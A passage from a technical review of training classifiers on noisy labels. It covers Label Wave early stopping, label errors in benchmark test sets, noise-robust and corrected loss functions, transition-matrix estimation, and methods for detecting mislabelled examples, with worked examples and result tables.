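1. After each epoch, record the network's predicted class for every training example.
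2. Count the examples whose predicted class differs from that of the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last k epochs to smooth out random variation.
4. Save the weights whenever the average reaches a new low.
5. Stop once the average has failed to reach a new low a set number of times (the patience), and restore the saved weights.

Suppose k is 3, the patience is 2, and the counts are as follows:

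| Epoch | Changed predictions | Average of last three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,000 | – |
| 3 | 7,000 | – |
| 4 | 5,600 | 7,200 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 5,867 |
| 6 | 5,200 | 5,267 |
| 7 | 5,800 | 5,333 |
| 8 | 6,500 | 5,833 |

The average is lowest at epoch 6. It is higher at epochs 7 and 8, so training stops after epoch 8 and the practitioner keeps the weights from epoch 6.

The method relies on a pattern that Yuan and colleagues observed in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. At first, predictions become steadier as the network learns the shared patterns. When it begins to fit many wrong labels, its predictions for other examples become unstable, and the network failed to classify more than half of the correctly labelled examples consistently over eight epochs. Much later, the predictions settle again because the network has memorized the labels. The method therefore has to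 stop at the first low point in prediction changes, even if a later one is lower.

Across datasets, networks, optimizers and noise rates up to 80%, the chosen epoch's test accuracy was less than one percentage point below the best epoch's. With the human label errors in Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10 annotations, the chosen epoch reached 75.98% and the best epoch 76.23%.

Yuan and colleagues also compared the method with ordinary validation on data held out from the noisy training set. With 40% symmetric noise and cross-entropy:

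| Stopping method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of data held out | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| 10% held out | 79.9% | 48.4% |
| 20% held out | 78.9% | 46.0% |
| 30% held out | 77.4% | 43.7% |
| Label Wave | 81.6% | 51.0% |

Much of Label Wave's advantage comes from training on all the data. It gained about 1.3 points over a 5% holdout on each dataset, but only 0.2 with one of the noise-tolerant methods on CIFAR-10. A practitioner could also train on the held-out examples by using validation to choose the number of epochs, then retraining on the whole dataset for that long. Still, Yuan and colleagues report that counting changed predictions led to better stopping epochs than validation accuracy did when both methods used the same small set of examples.

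Label Wave doesn't work when labels are nearly clean or when strong regularization prevents the unstable stage, because there is no turning point to find. Yuan and colleagues point out that early stopping may not be necessary in these cases. The value of k matters little as long as there is some smoothing. The correlation between the count and test accuracy was −0.86 without smoothing, −0.96 with k = 3 and −0.94 with k = 10.

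### Errors in well-known test sets

Public benchmarks also have noisy test labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten popular datasets. An algorithm flagged labels that disagreed with a trained model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers confirmed it. About half of the flagged labels were wrong.

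| Dataset | Contents | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | Photographs | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 5.85% |
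| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.12% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%, which is a lower bound because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they disputed 16% of the labels, which raises the estimate for ImageNet to about 20%. More than half of the disputed images showed objects from two listed classes. Volkov and colleagues, who accept the original label if its object appears anywhere in the picture, estimate the rate at about 12%.

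Correcting the label errors that Northcutt and colleagues found in ImageNet barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But the ranking nearly reversed on the images whose labels they had corrected. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on these images by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. To simulate noisier datasets, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images so that the corrected ones made up a larger share of the test set. ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels when that share rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

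Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the systematic mistakes in the training labels, which recur in the test labels. But their selection of images probably exaggerates the reversal. They used a ResNet-50 to flag ImageNet images, and included an image in the corrected set only if workers agreed with the algorithm's suggested label. This favours ResNet-50 and similar networks. ResNet-50 rose from 20th place to second.

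A newer relabelling didn't start from one model's disagreements. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had trained annotators relabel all 31,250 validation images in 625 ImageNet classes, with suggestions from a model on screen. They then scored 13 models on both sets of labels:

| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet labels | 90.1% (1st) | 90.0% (1st) |
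| EfficientNetV2-XL, trained on ImageNet labels | 85.3% (3rd) | 86.5% (5th) |
| SigLIP 2 (so400M), trained to match images with text | 83.3% (6th) | 86.8% (4th) |
| GPT-4o, a general-purpose model | 76.4% (9th) | 82.4% (9th) |

The top two and bottom five models kept their ranks, and the rest moved by at most two places. The gaps changed more than the order, with the gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02 falling from 13.7 points to 7.7. Some of the overall improvement comes from easier scoring, since the new labels accept any listed object in a picture and count every answer as correct if it contains none. But the easier scoring applies to every model, and EVA-02 didn't gain from it.

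The original label was wrong for about 14% of these images. A classifier that always named an object in the picture could therefore score at most about 86% on the original labels, apart from a few near-synonymous classes. EVA-02 scored 90.1%, so it reproduces some of the wrong labels. It probably learned the same mistakes from its training labels, which came from the same dataset.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a benchmark of scanned documents and finds that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, yet the best published accuracy is 98.8%. A model with that score disagrees with only 1.2% of the test labels, so if the test set has the same error rate, the model must reproduce at least about 89% of the wrong ones. About 35% of the test pages also have a near-duplicate in the training set, which makes wrong labels easier to reproduce. Successive versions of one leading model differ by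 0.19 to 0.82 points, far less than the share of wrong labels.

Test sets made of deliberately hard examples can have even more errors. Their makers often keep only images that existing models get wrong, which can include images that the models classified correctly but whose labels are wrong. Guo (2026) measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using Volkov and colleagues' new labels. Among the ImageNet validation images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% overall. ImageNet-Hard was built with such a filter. About half of its images come from ImageNet, and 32% of those had no correct label among the accepted answers.

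Correcting the labels had little effect on rankings there too. Guo rescored the ImageNet half using only the classes that annotators had found in each image. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the top ten models moved by at most two places. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.93. Under a looser scoring that also accepted the original labels, the best model gained 8 points, partly because it still got credit for naming objects that weren't in the image.

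Benchmarks for language models have similar errors, and new benchmarks often inherit them by reusing old questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searches for these errors with a statistical method from educational testing that uses many models' answers to estimate the characteristics of each question. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no objective answer, compared with 3% of the others. One reward model (a model that grades answers) agreed with 78% of the labels identified as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%, which is consistent with it having seen the benchmark during training.

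## Changing the loss function to tolerate wrong labels

Early stopping keeps the usual training loss and limits how long a network trains. Other methods change the loss so that reducing it on noisy labels also reduces it on clean ones. A robust loss does this without knowledge of the noise, whereas loss correction needs the transition matrix T.

### When the losses add up to a constant

Under class-preserving symmetric noise, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on noisy labels also makes the fewest on clean ones. Training can't minimize the number of mistakes directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no predictions and so gives no gradient. Networks are instead trained to minimize a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which may not have the same property.

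Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that one condition is enough. Let L(k) be the loss an example would have if its recorded label were k. A loss is symmetric if these K values have the same sum whatever the network outputs:

L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K) = C.

For an example of true class y, the losses on the wrong labels then add up to C − L(y), so the expected loss under symmetric noise is

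(1 − η)·L(y) + η/(K − 1)·(C − L(y)) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1))·L(y) + ηC/(K − 1).

This is the earlier formula for the noisy error, with the loss in place of the mistake. So under class-preserving noise, the classifier with the lowest expected noisy loss also has the lowest expected clean loss.

Mean absolute error (MAE) meets the condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, which is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. The result is 2 − 2p_ỹ, where p_ỹ is the predicted probability of the recorded class, and summing this over all K possible labels gives 2K − 2 for any prediction. Cross-entropy doesn't meet the condition because its sum depends on the prediction. With ten classes, the sum is 23.0 if the network gives every class 10%, and 41.5 if it gives one class 91% and the others 1% each.

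The two losses also favor different outputs. For a cat in Example 1, the expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network's output matches the noisy label probabilities, while the expected MAE is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the most likely recorded label. Both networks predict "cat", so with unlimited data a flexible network could tolerate this noise even with cross-entropy. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) make this point in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* and expect changes to the loss to help because real training sets are finite.

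For asymmetric noise, the proof by Ghosh and colleagues also requires that the best classifier has zero loss on clean data and that, within each class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one. Example 2 meets the second requirement, but it meets the first only if the classes don't overlap. Where they overlap, some inputs that probably belong to A have B as their most likely recorded label, and MAE trains the network to predict B for them with certainty.

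Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on six image and text datasets with noisy labels and tested them on clean labels. With 60% symmetric noise, networks trained with mean absolute error (MAE) reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST and 53.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.9% and 30.8% for cross-entropy. With clean training labels, accuracy on a large collection of news stories was four percentage points lower with MAE than with cross-entropy.

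### Why mean absolute error trains slowly

The gradient of MAE with respect to the score of class j is

∂L/∂zⱼ = 2p_ỹ · (pⱼ − 1[j = ỹ]),

which is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by 2p_ỹ. For the cat photograph labelled "dog" in the earlier gradient example, the label pulls on the dog score with a strength of 0.97 under cross-entropy but only 0.06 under MAE. This protects the network from wrong labels. But a correct label that the network hasn't learned yet also has a low probability. An untrained network with 100 classes gives each label about 1%, so every example pulls with a strength of about 0.02, and training barely gets started.

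Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, measured the delay on CIFAR-100 with clean labels. Cross-entropy reached 39.9% test accuracy after seven epochs, while MAE never exceeded 38.3% in 2,000 epochs. In their main experiments with noise, MAE also did worse than cross-entropy on all three datasets at every noise rate, contrary to what Ghosh and colleagues found.

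Part of the disagreement probably comes from when the researchers measured accuracy. Zhang and Sabuncu's main results come from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, which excludes much of cross-entropy's overfitting. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise and a smaller network, they reported accuracy after the last epoch, and MAE scored 74.3% while cross-entropy scored 62.4%.

### Two compromises

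Generalized cross-entropy, which Zhang and Sabuncu proposed, has a parameter q between 0 and 1:

L_q = (1 − p_ỹ^q)/q.

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at q = 1 it is half of MAE. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_ỹ^q, so a larger q gives less weight to examples whose labels the network finds unlikely. The loss is approximately symmetric. With ten classes and q = 0.7, its sum over all labels stays between 11.4 and 12.9, whereas the sum for cross-entropy has no upper limit.

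In their experiments, a larger q delayed overfitting, and at 20% noise a network trained with q = 0.8 didn't overfit. On clean data, a larger q slowed training and reduced accuracy. They settled on q = 0.7, which gave 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, compared with 48.2% for cross-entropy.

Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term to cross-entropy instead. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, swapped the roles of the label and the prediction in the cross-entropy formula, which puts the logarithm on the label. The logarithm of zero is infinite, so they replaced it with a negative constant A. The swapped term then reduces to −A·(1 − p_ỹ), which equals MAE when A = −2. The full loss is

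L = −α·log p_ỹ − β·A·(1 − p_ỹ).

Symmetric cross-entropy is named for its use of cross-entropy in both directions. It does not meet the symmetry condition, because it still contains ordinary cross-entropy. A large α makes training faster but allows more overfitting, while β and A both set the weight of the robust term. Wang and colleagues used α = 0.1 and β = 1 on CIFAR-10, but α = 6 and β = 0.1 on CIFAR-100, where networks learn more slowly.

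The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes up the score of the recorded label, using q = 0.7 for generalized cross-entropy and α = 0.1, β = 1 and A = −4 for symmetric cross-entropy. Changing the learning rate rescales a whole column, so only the pattern within each column matters.

| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | Generalized | Symmetric | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
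| 10% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Cross-entropy puts the most weight on the labels the network finds least likely, while the other three losses put the most weight on labels it finds about as likely as not.

Wang and colleagues compared these losses on CIFAR-10 with clean test labels. They also tested forward correction, described below, using the true transition matrix.

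| Loss | No added noise | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.3% | 78.7% | 34.8% | 78.5% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 86.8% | 82.4% | 40.8% | 75.3% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 89.3% | 85.3% | 53.8% | 80.6% |
| Forward correction, true T | 89.4% | 81.4% | 47.1% | 85.7% |

Robust losses helped less with the asymmetric noise, which makes only about 20% of all labels wrong, and generalized cross-entropy did worse than ordinary cross-entropy. Zhang and Sabuncu found the same and suggested that networks become confident in wrong labels when those labels all point to one similar class. Wang and colleagues also changed β for this setting, which gave their method an advantage that a practitioner wouldn't have without knowing the type of noise.

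On Clothing1M, whose label errors are real, the differences were smaller. Symmetric cross-entropy reached 71.0% accuracy, generalized cross-entropy 69.8% and cross-entropy 68.8%. Both robust losses are still in use. *NLKI* (2025) applies them to small models that answer questions about images, on datasets where 10% to 30% of the labels are wrong. It starts training with plain cross-entropy, then switches to a robust loss.

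### Normalized, linear and clipped losses

Any positive loss becomes symmetric when it is divided by its sum over all possible labels, because the resulting losses always add up to 1. *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions* (2023) reviews this formula. Networks often underfit with normalized losses. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) describes one remedy, which is to add a second robust loss that directly lowers the probabilities of classes other than the given label.

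Their own method subtracts the average over all labels instead of dividing by the sum. For cross-entropy, this leaves a loss that is linear in the scores:

L = −z_ỹ + (z₁ + … + z_K)/K.

Under this loss, every example contributes a gradient of the same size, however well the network already fits it. In Example 1, the summed gradient on the true class's score starts at −50 with either loss. It shrinks to zero with cross-entropy but stays at −50 with the linear loss, so the correctly labelled majority keeps its influence.

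Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that, among losses that treat all classes alike and never rise as the recorded label's score rises, the linear loss is essentially the only one that is both convex and symmetric. Long and Servedio's result about convex boosters does not cover it, because the losses they consider can't fall below zero. The linear loss can fall without limit as the scores grow, so training must keep the scores small.

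Logit clipping directly limits a network's scores ("logits"). If the norm (length) of an example's logit vector exceeds a chosen limit, the method scales the vector down to that limit. With two classes and a limit of 2, no probability can fall below about 5.6%, so the cross-entropy on a wrong label can't exceed 2.9. The limit also prevents the network from fitting any label perfectly.

### Forward correction

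Loss correction uses the transition matrix to account for how the labels went wrong. The forward version, which Patrini and colleagues studied, leaves the recorded label alone and converts the network's prediction into a prediction of the recorded label. If the network gives class i a probability pᵢ, the probability of recording ỹ is the sum of pᵢ·Tᵢỹ over all classes, and the loss is

L = −log Σᵢ pᵢ·Tᵢỹ.

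In Example 2, the forward loss is −log(0.6·p_A) when the recorded label is A and −log(0.4·p_A + p_B) when it is B. Suppose an input belongs to A with probability 0.7, so its recorded label is A with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Cross-entropy trains the network to output 0.42 for A, so it wrongly predicts B. The forward loss is lowest when 0.6·p_A = 0.42, so p_A = 0.7, which is the correct probability. Forward correction can therefore recover the right answer even when the noise isn't class-preserving.

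The correction also reduces the effect of a wrong label on training. If the network gives an example of class A a 95% probability of being A but the recorded label is B, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of A is 0.95 under cross-entropy and 0.07 under the forward loss.

### Backward correction and negative losses

Backward correction changes the loss instead of the prediction. It calculates the loss for every possible label, then multiplies the list of losses by the inverse of T. In Example 2, the inverse is

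| | Loss(A) | Loss(B) |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded label A | 1.667 | −0.667 |
| Recorded label B | 0 | 1 |

An example with the label A therefore gets the loss 1.667 × loss(A) − 0.667 × loss(B), and an example with the label B keeps loss(B). To check this, take an example that truly belongs to A. Its expected corrected loss is

0.6 × (1.667 × loss(A) − 0.667 × loss(B)) + 0.4 × loss(B) = loss(A),

which is its loss with a clean label. For every classifier, then, the expected corrected loss on noisy data equals the ordinary loss on clean data. Forward correction guarantees only that the best classifier is the same for both.

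The negative coefficient causes trouble in practice because the corrected loss falls without limit as the network becomes more confident in the given label. If the network gives an example labelled A a 95% probability of A, loss(A) is 0.05 and loss(B) is 3.00, so the corrected loss is about −1.9. At 99.9% it is −4.6. A label with a probability of 95% pulls with a strength of 0.05 under cross-entropy but 0.72 under backward correction, where the pull never drops below 0.667.

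In Example 2, 300 examples of A are labeled A and 200 are labeled B. As long as the network treats all 500 alike, the positive losses on the 200 balance the negative losses on the 300. If the network learns to tell the two groups apart, it can predict B for the 200, which reduces their loss to zero, and move its predicted probability of A for the 300 ever closer to 1. Memorizing the wrong labels then lowers the total loss without limit.

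Heavier noise makes the coefficients larger. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, the inverse of T has 1.72 on the diagonal and −0.08 elsewhere. At 80% noise, these become 8.2 and −0.8, so small random differences between batches have much larger effects. Patrini and colleagues suggest mixing T with the identity matrix before inverting it, which amounts to assuming less noise.

They compared both corrections on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 60% of the labels in the affected classes changed to a similar class, so the wrong label was more common than the right one. They ran each experiment once and tested on clean labels.

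| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no added noise | 90.1% | 68.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 53.6% | 17.1% |
| Backward, true T | 74.3% | 36.8% |
| Forward, true T | 87.6% | 68.4% |
| Backward, estimated T | 66.7% | 18.5% |
| Forward, estimated T | 77.6% | 15.9% |

With the true matrix, forward correction removed almost all the damage on CIFAR-100. With an estimated matrix, it did worse than no correction.

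Forward correction doesn't prevent memorization, even with the true matrix. In Example 2, the forward loss on an example labelled B is lowest when the network predicts B with certainty, whether or not the label is right. As Zhang and Sabuncu point out, a network that can fit each example separately will therefore learn to predict the recorded labels, just as it would with cross-entropy. On MNIST with 60% symmetric noise, Wang and colleagues' network reached 69.8% accuracy with forward correction and the true matrix, compared with 97.4% with symmetric cross-entropy.

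*Label Noise: Correcting the Forward-Correction* (2023) proposes a lower limit on the training loss, because noisy labels are partly random and no general rule can predict them perfectly. In the paper's Example 1, even a perfect classifier with the true noise matrix has an average forward loss of 1.55, so a network with a lower training loss has probably begun to memorize the labels. Robust losses don't remove the need for such limits, since early stopping still helped in most of Toner and Storkey's settings.

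Loss correction also acts on the network's output probabilities, not directly on its internal features. Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) argue in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* that it therefore does little to help a network recognize inputs from classes absent from its training data, a task that often relies on those features.

### Estimating the transition matrix

Patrini and colleagues estimate T from the noisy data alone, using anchor points, which are inputs that certainly belong to one class. If an input certainly belongs to class i, the probabilities of its recorded labels are exactly row i of the matrix. The procedure is:

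1. Train a network on the noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy.
2. For each class, find the input to which the network gives the highest probability of that class. (On most datasets they used the 97th percentile instead of the maximum.)
3. Use the network's probabilities for that input as the class's row of T.
4. Train the network again with the corrected loss.

If no input certainly belongs to a class, the estimated row for that class mixes in the labels of other classes. If the first network has memorized some labels, it will be too confident, and the noise rates in the matrix will be too low.

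In Example 2, suppose we estimate the chance that the dataset records an A as A to be t, when it is really 0.6. The forward-corrected network predicts A when the probability of A is above t/1.2. The true value, t = 0.6, gives the correct threshold of 50%. A network that has memorized some labels might give t = 0.8 and a threshold of 67%. An anchor point that is only 90% likely to be an A gives t = 0.54 and a threshold of 45%. An error in t therefore shifts the decision for every input near the boundary of class A, and more training data won't correct it.

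Errors in the estimated matrix grow with the number of classes, K, because the matrix has K² entries and each class has fewer examples. On CIFAR-100 with 20% symmetric noise, Zhang and Sabuncu's network reached 63.2% test accuracy with the true matrix, 58.7% with plain cross-entropy and 39.2% with an estimated matrix.

A small trusted set gives a more direct estimate of T. Once people have checked the labels of a few thousand examples, the practitioner can count how often each true class received each label in the dataset. Patrini and colleagues did this on Clothing1M, using 50,000 images with both noisy and checked labels. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%. Training the corrected network further on the checked images raised accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 75.2% from training on those images alone. In this case, the checked labels were much more useful as training data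 than for estimating T.

Other methods learn T and the classifier at the same time, treating the entries of the matrix as extra weights. However, different combinations of matrix and classifier can fit the noisy labels equally well. In Example 2, a classifier that gives A a probability of 100%, combined with the true matrix, predicts the same probabilities for the recorded labels as a classifier that gives A 60%, combined with a matrix that assumes no noise. These methods therefore need an extra rule to choose between the combinations. VolMinNet, for example, looks for the matrix with the smallest determinant among those that fit the labels, which in effect attributes as much of the randomness as possible to label errors.

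### When one matrix is not enough

A single matrix describes instance-dependent noise only on average. If half of each class is blurred in the first section's example of cat, dog and horse photographs, averaging the sharp and blurred rows gives a matrix in which 74% of cats are recorded as cats and 21% as dogs. A blurred photograph that is a cat with probability 55% and a dog with probability 45% is recorded as "cat" 43% of the time and "dog" 47%. Correcting these figures with the matrix for blurred photographs recovers the 55% and 45%, but correcting them with the average matrix gives 46% for cat, 48% for dog and 6% for horse, so the classifier picks dog instead of cat.

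A separate matrix for each input would solve this, but the noisy data don't contain enough information to estimate these matrices. With ten classes, we can estimate at most nine independent numbers about an input from the data, the probabilities of its recorded labels. But there are 99 unknowns, 90 in the input's matrix and nine in its true class probabilities.

Any method for this kind of noise therefore has to add assumptions. Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, assume that each input has one part that determines its true class and another, such as the lighting in a photograph, that influences labelling errors. They prove that the matrix can be approximated if the second part can be recovered. To learn the parts, their method treats the labels that two networks fit easily as correct, so it also depends on that selection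 being accurate.

### Conformal margin risk minimization

Some recent methods avoid modelling the noise. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, add a term to an existing loss that gives less weight to doubtful labels. The method works on one batch at a time:

1. Calculate each example's margin, M, which is the probability of its recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class.
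2. Find the threshold τ below which a fraction α of the batch's margins fall.
3. Give each example a weight w = 1/(1 + exp(−(M − τ))), which is higher for margins above the threshold.
4. Add λ times the average of −M·w to the loss.

Suppose a network assigns a photograph probabilities of 95% for "cat" and 3% for "dog", and the threshold is zero. The margin is 0.92 if the recorded label is "cat" and −0.92 if it is "dog". The new term pushes the margin up about nine times as hard when the label is "cat" as when it is "dog", whereas cross-entropy pushes much harder when the label is wrong.

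On three image datasets with 20% synthetic noise, adding the term to four losses raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points. The gains ranged from 0.02 to 3.4 points, and the largest was with generalized cross-entropy on photographs of food. With the human label errors in CIFAR-100, adding the term raised the accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen features from 83.2% to 84.0%. But on a table of census records with 20% noise, it lowered accuracy with generalized cross-entropy from 80.4% to 80.0%.

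Shi and colleagues' method needs neither T nor a clean subset. Their theorem assumes only that the margins have a smooth distribution with some examples near the threshold. It bounds the gap between the noisy training objective and its clean counterpart, but the bound includes the distance between the noisy and clean label distributions. That distance doesn't shrink with more data, so the guarantee is weak when many labels are wrong. They also chose α and λ by grid search, and some of the smaller gains may come from this extra tuning.

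## Finding wrong labels and training without them

A robust loss applies the same formula to every example, while other methods assess each label separately. Detection methods list the labels that are probably wrong, so that a practitioner can remove or correct them and then train an ordinary classifier. Sample selection and label correction assess labels during training and update those assessments as the network learns.

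### Neighbours and votes

The oldest filter, proposed by Wilson in 1972, compares each example with its nearest neighbours and deletes it if most of them have a different label. With two classes and 20% symmetric noise, if an example's three nearest neighbours share its true class, most of them are mislabelled 10.4% of the time. The filter therefore deletes 89.6% of the mislabelled examples and 10.4% of the correctly labelled ones, which reduces the noise rate from 20% to 2.8%.

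The filter, like the nearest-neighbour classifier, does worse near class boundaries, where it deletes more of the correct labels. With a large k, it deletes entire small pockets of a class, even when every label is right.

Distances between raw pixels mean little, so newer versions compare images by the internal features of a trained network. *An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the neighbours' disagreement with the distance to the nearest cluster centre and, in one version, a measure of how badly the network fitted the label during training. The method then fits two bell curves to these measurements to separate clean from noisy examples, which avoids setting a threshold by hand. With 40% symmetric noise on 100 ImageNet classes, it found at least 98% of the wrong labels. However, Fang and colleagues tested only symmetric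 noise, and the cluster distance ignores the label, so a cat labelled "dog" can still be close to the centre of the cat cluster.

Brodley and Friedl's voting filter of 1999 uses several different classifiers instead of neighbours. Cross-validation ensures that each classifier judges only examples that it did not train on. A majority filter deletes an example if most of the classifiers disagree with its label, and a consensus filter does so only if all of them disagree. Suppose each of three classifiers disagrees with 20% of correct labels and 90% of wrong ones, independently of the others:

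| Filter | Correct labels deleted | Wrong labels deleted |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 20% | 90% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 97.2% |
| Consensus of three | 0.8% | 72.9% |

Real classifiers tend to make the same mistakes on hard examples, so the gains from voting are smaller in practice. Brodley and Friedl recommended consensus when data are scarce and majority voting when they are plentiful.

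### Confident learning

Disagreement between a prediction and a label is a poor signal when the classifier has learned the noise. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, adjust for this by comparing each probability with what is typical for its class:

1. Train with cross-validation, so that every example gets predicted probabilities from a model that did not train on it.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
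3. Count an example as a member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the most probable class. If it reaches none, leave it out.
4. Arrange the counts by recorded label and estimated true class, and rescale each row to the number of examples with that label.
5. Remove the examples whose estimated class differs from their label, and train again.

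In Example 2, 40% of class A is labelled B, and all of class B is labelled correctly. If the classes don't overlap and the model's probabilities match the noisy label rates exactly, each member of A gets 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and each member of B gets 1 for B. The threshold for A is 0.6, and the threshold for B is (500 × 1 + 200 × 0.4)/700, or about 0.83. All 200 mislabelled examples reach the threshold for A and miss the one for B, so the method finds every wrong label.

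Now suppose 60% of A were labelled B. The model would predict B for every input, so comparing predictions with labels would flag only the correctly labelled members of A. The threshold for A would fall to 0.4, which every member of A still reaches, so the method would again find all the wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method works if each label is more common among members of its own class than in any other class, and if the errors in the model's probabilities stay within certain limits.

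Real models give less tidy probabilities. The counts for Example 2 might be:

| Recorded label | Counted as A | Counted as B | Not counted | Rescaled A | Rescaled B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (300 examples) | 270 | 10 | 20 | 289 | 11 |
| B (700 examples) | 160 | 400 | 140 | 200 | 500 |

The noise rate estimated from the rescaled table is 211/1,000, or 21%, and the estimated share of A labelled as B is 200/489, or 41%. Both are close to the true values of 20% and 40%. The default version removes the 170 examples counted in a class other than their label. Another version removes the 200 examples labelled B with the lowest probability of B, and the 11 labelled A with the lowest probability of A. Removal leaves too few examples of A, so each remaining one gets a weight of 489/289, or about 1.7, in the final training.

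The method assumes that label errors depend only on the true class, which isn't true of human labeling errors. It also relies on the model's predicted probabilities, and Fang and colleagues point out that these become less reliable when the model trains on noisy labels. Northcutt later used the method with Athalye and Mueller to find label errors in ten public test sets.

### Losses and margins during training

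Cross-validation requires several training runs, but the small-loss criterion, which treats examples with low loss as correctly labeled, needs only one. It works because networks usually learn shared patterns before they memorize wrong labels. If a network gives a photograph a 95% probability of "cat" and 3% of "dog", the loss is 0.05 with the label "cat" and 3.5 with the label "dog". The theoretical cut-off of log 2 applies only to two classes, so practitioners usually set the cut-off from the noise rate or fit it to the losses. The difference in loss disappears once the network has memorized the wrong labels.

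*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reduces this problem by averaging each example's margin over the training run. The margin is the score of the example's recorded label minus the highest score of any other class. If a mislabelled example has margins of −3, −2.5, −2, −1 and 0.5 over five epochs, the network has fitted the wrong label by the end, but the average margin is still −1.6.

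"Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking" chooses a cut-off by moving a random sample of training examples into an invented extra class. These examples are all mislabelled, so their margins show what to expect from other mislabelled examples in that dataset. Any other example counts as mislabelled if its average margin is no higher than the 99th percentile of the invented class. A second run with a different sample checks the examples moved in the first.

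On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, a network trained to the end on all the data had a test error of 43.3%. Removing the flagged examples reduced the error to 12.5%, compared with 9.7% for training on only the correctly labelled examples. When 40% of each class instead had the label of the next class, filtering reduced the error only from 43.7% to 41.3%. If 40% of birds have the label "dog", the network learns that "dog" is a likely label for a bird. The mislabelled birds then have higher margins than the examples in the invented class, so the method does not flag them.

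### Which detector finds the most errors

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* compares these approaches by breaking each detector into parts: whether the model trained on the examples it judges, how the detector measures disagreement with the label, and how it combines those measurements across epochs. Each detector flags as many examples as there are wrong labels in the dataset, and its score is the share of wrong labels it misses. Because the two counts are equal, this score is also the share of flagged labels that are correct.

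The tests covered 17 scenarios: six with artificial noise on CIFAR images, four with real label errors and seven with symmetric noise in tables. The most reliable detector was a new combination, which averages the predicted probabilities over all epochs and then compares the recorded label with its strongest rival. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels that four detectors missed:

| Dataset and noise | Loss at the last epoch | Average margin | Confident learning, default | New combination |
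|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | 9.0 | 7.1 | 23.8 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% pair noise | 13.3 | 8.3 | 23.1 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% pair noise | 49.3 | 22.2 | 44.6 | 17.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human errors | 15.8 | 13.1 | 27.8 | 12.6 |
| Clothing1M, 38% web errors | 32.3 | 29.1 | 41.6 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N, 19% web errors | 43.8 | 37.7 | 66.3 | 35.1 |

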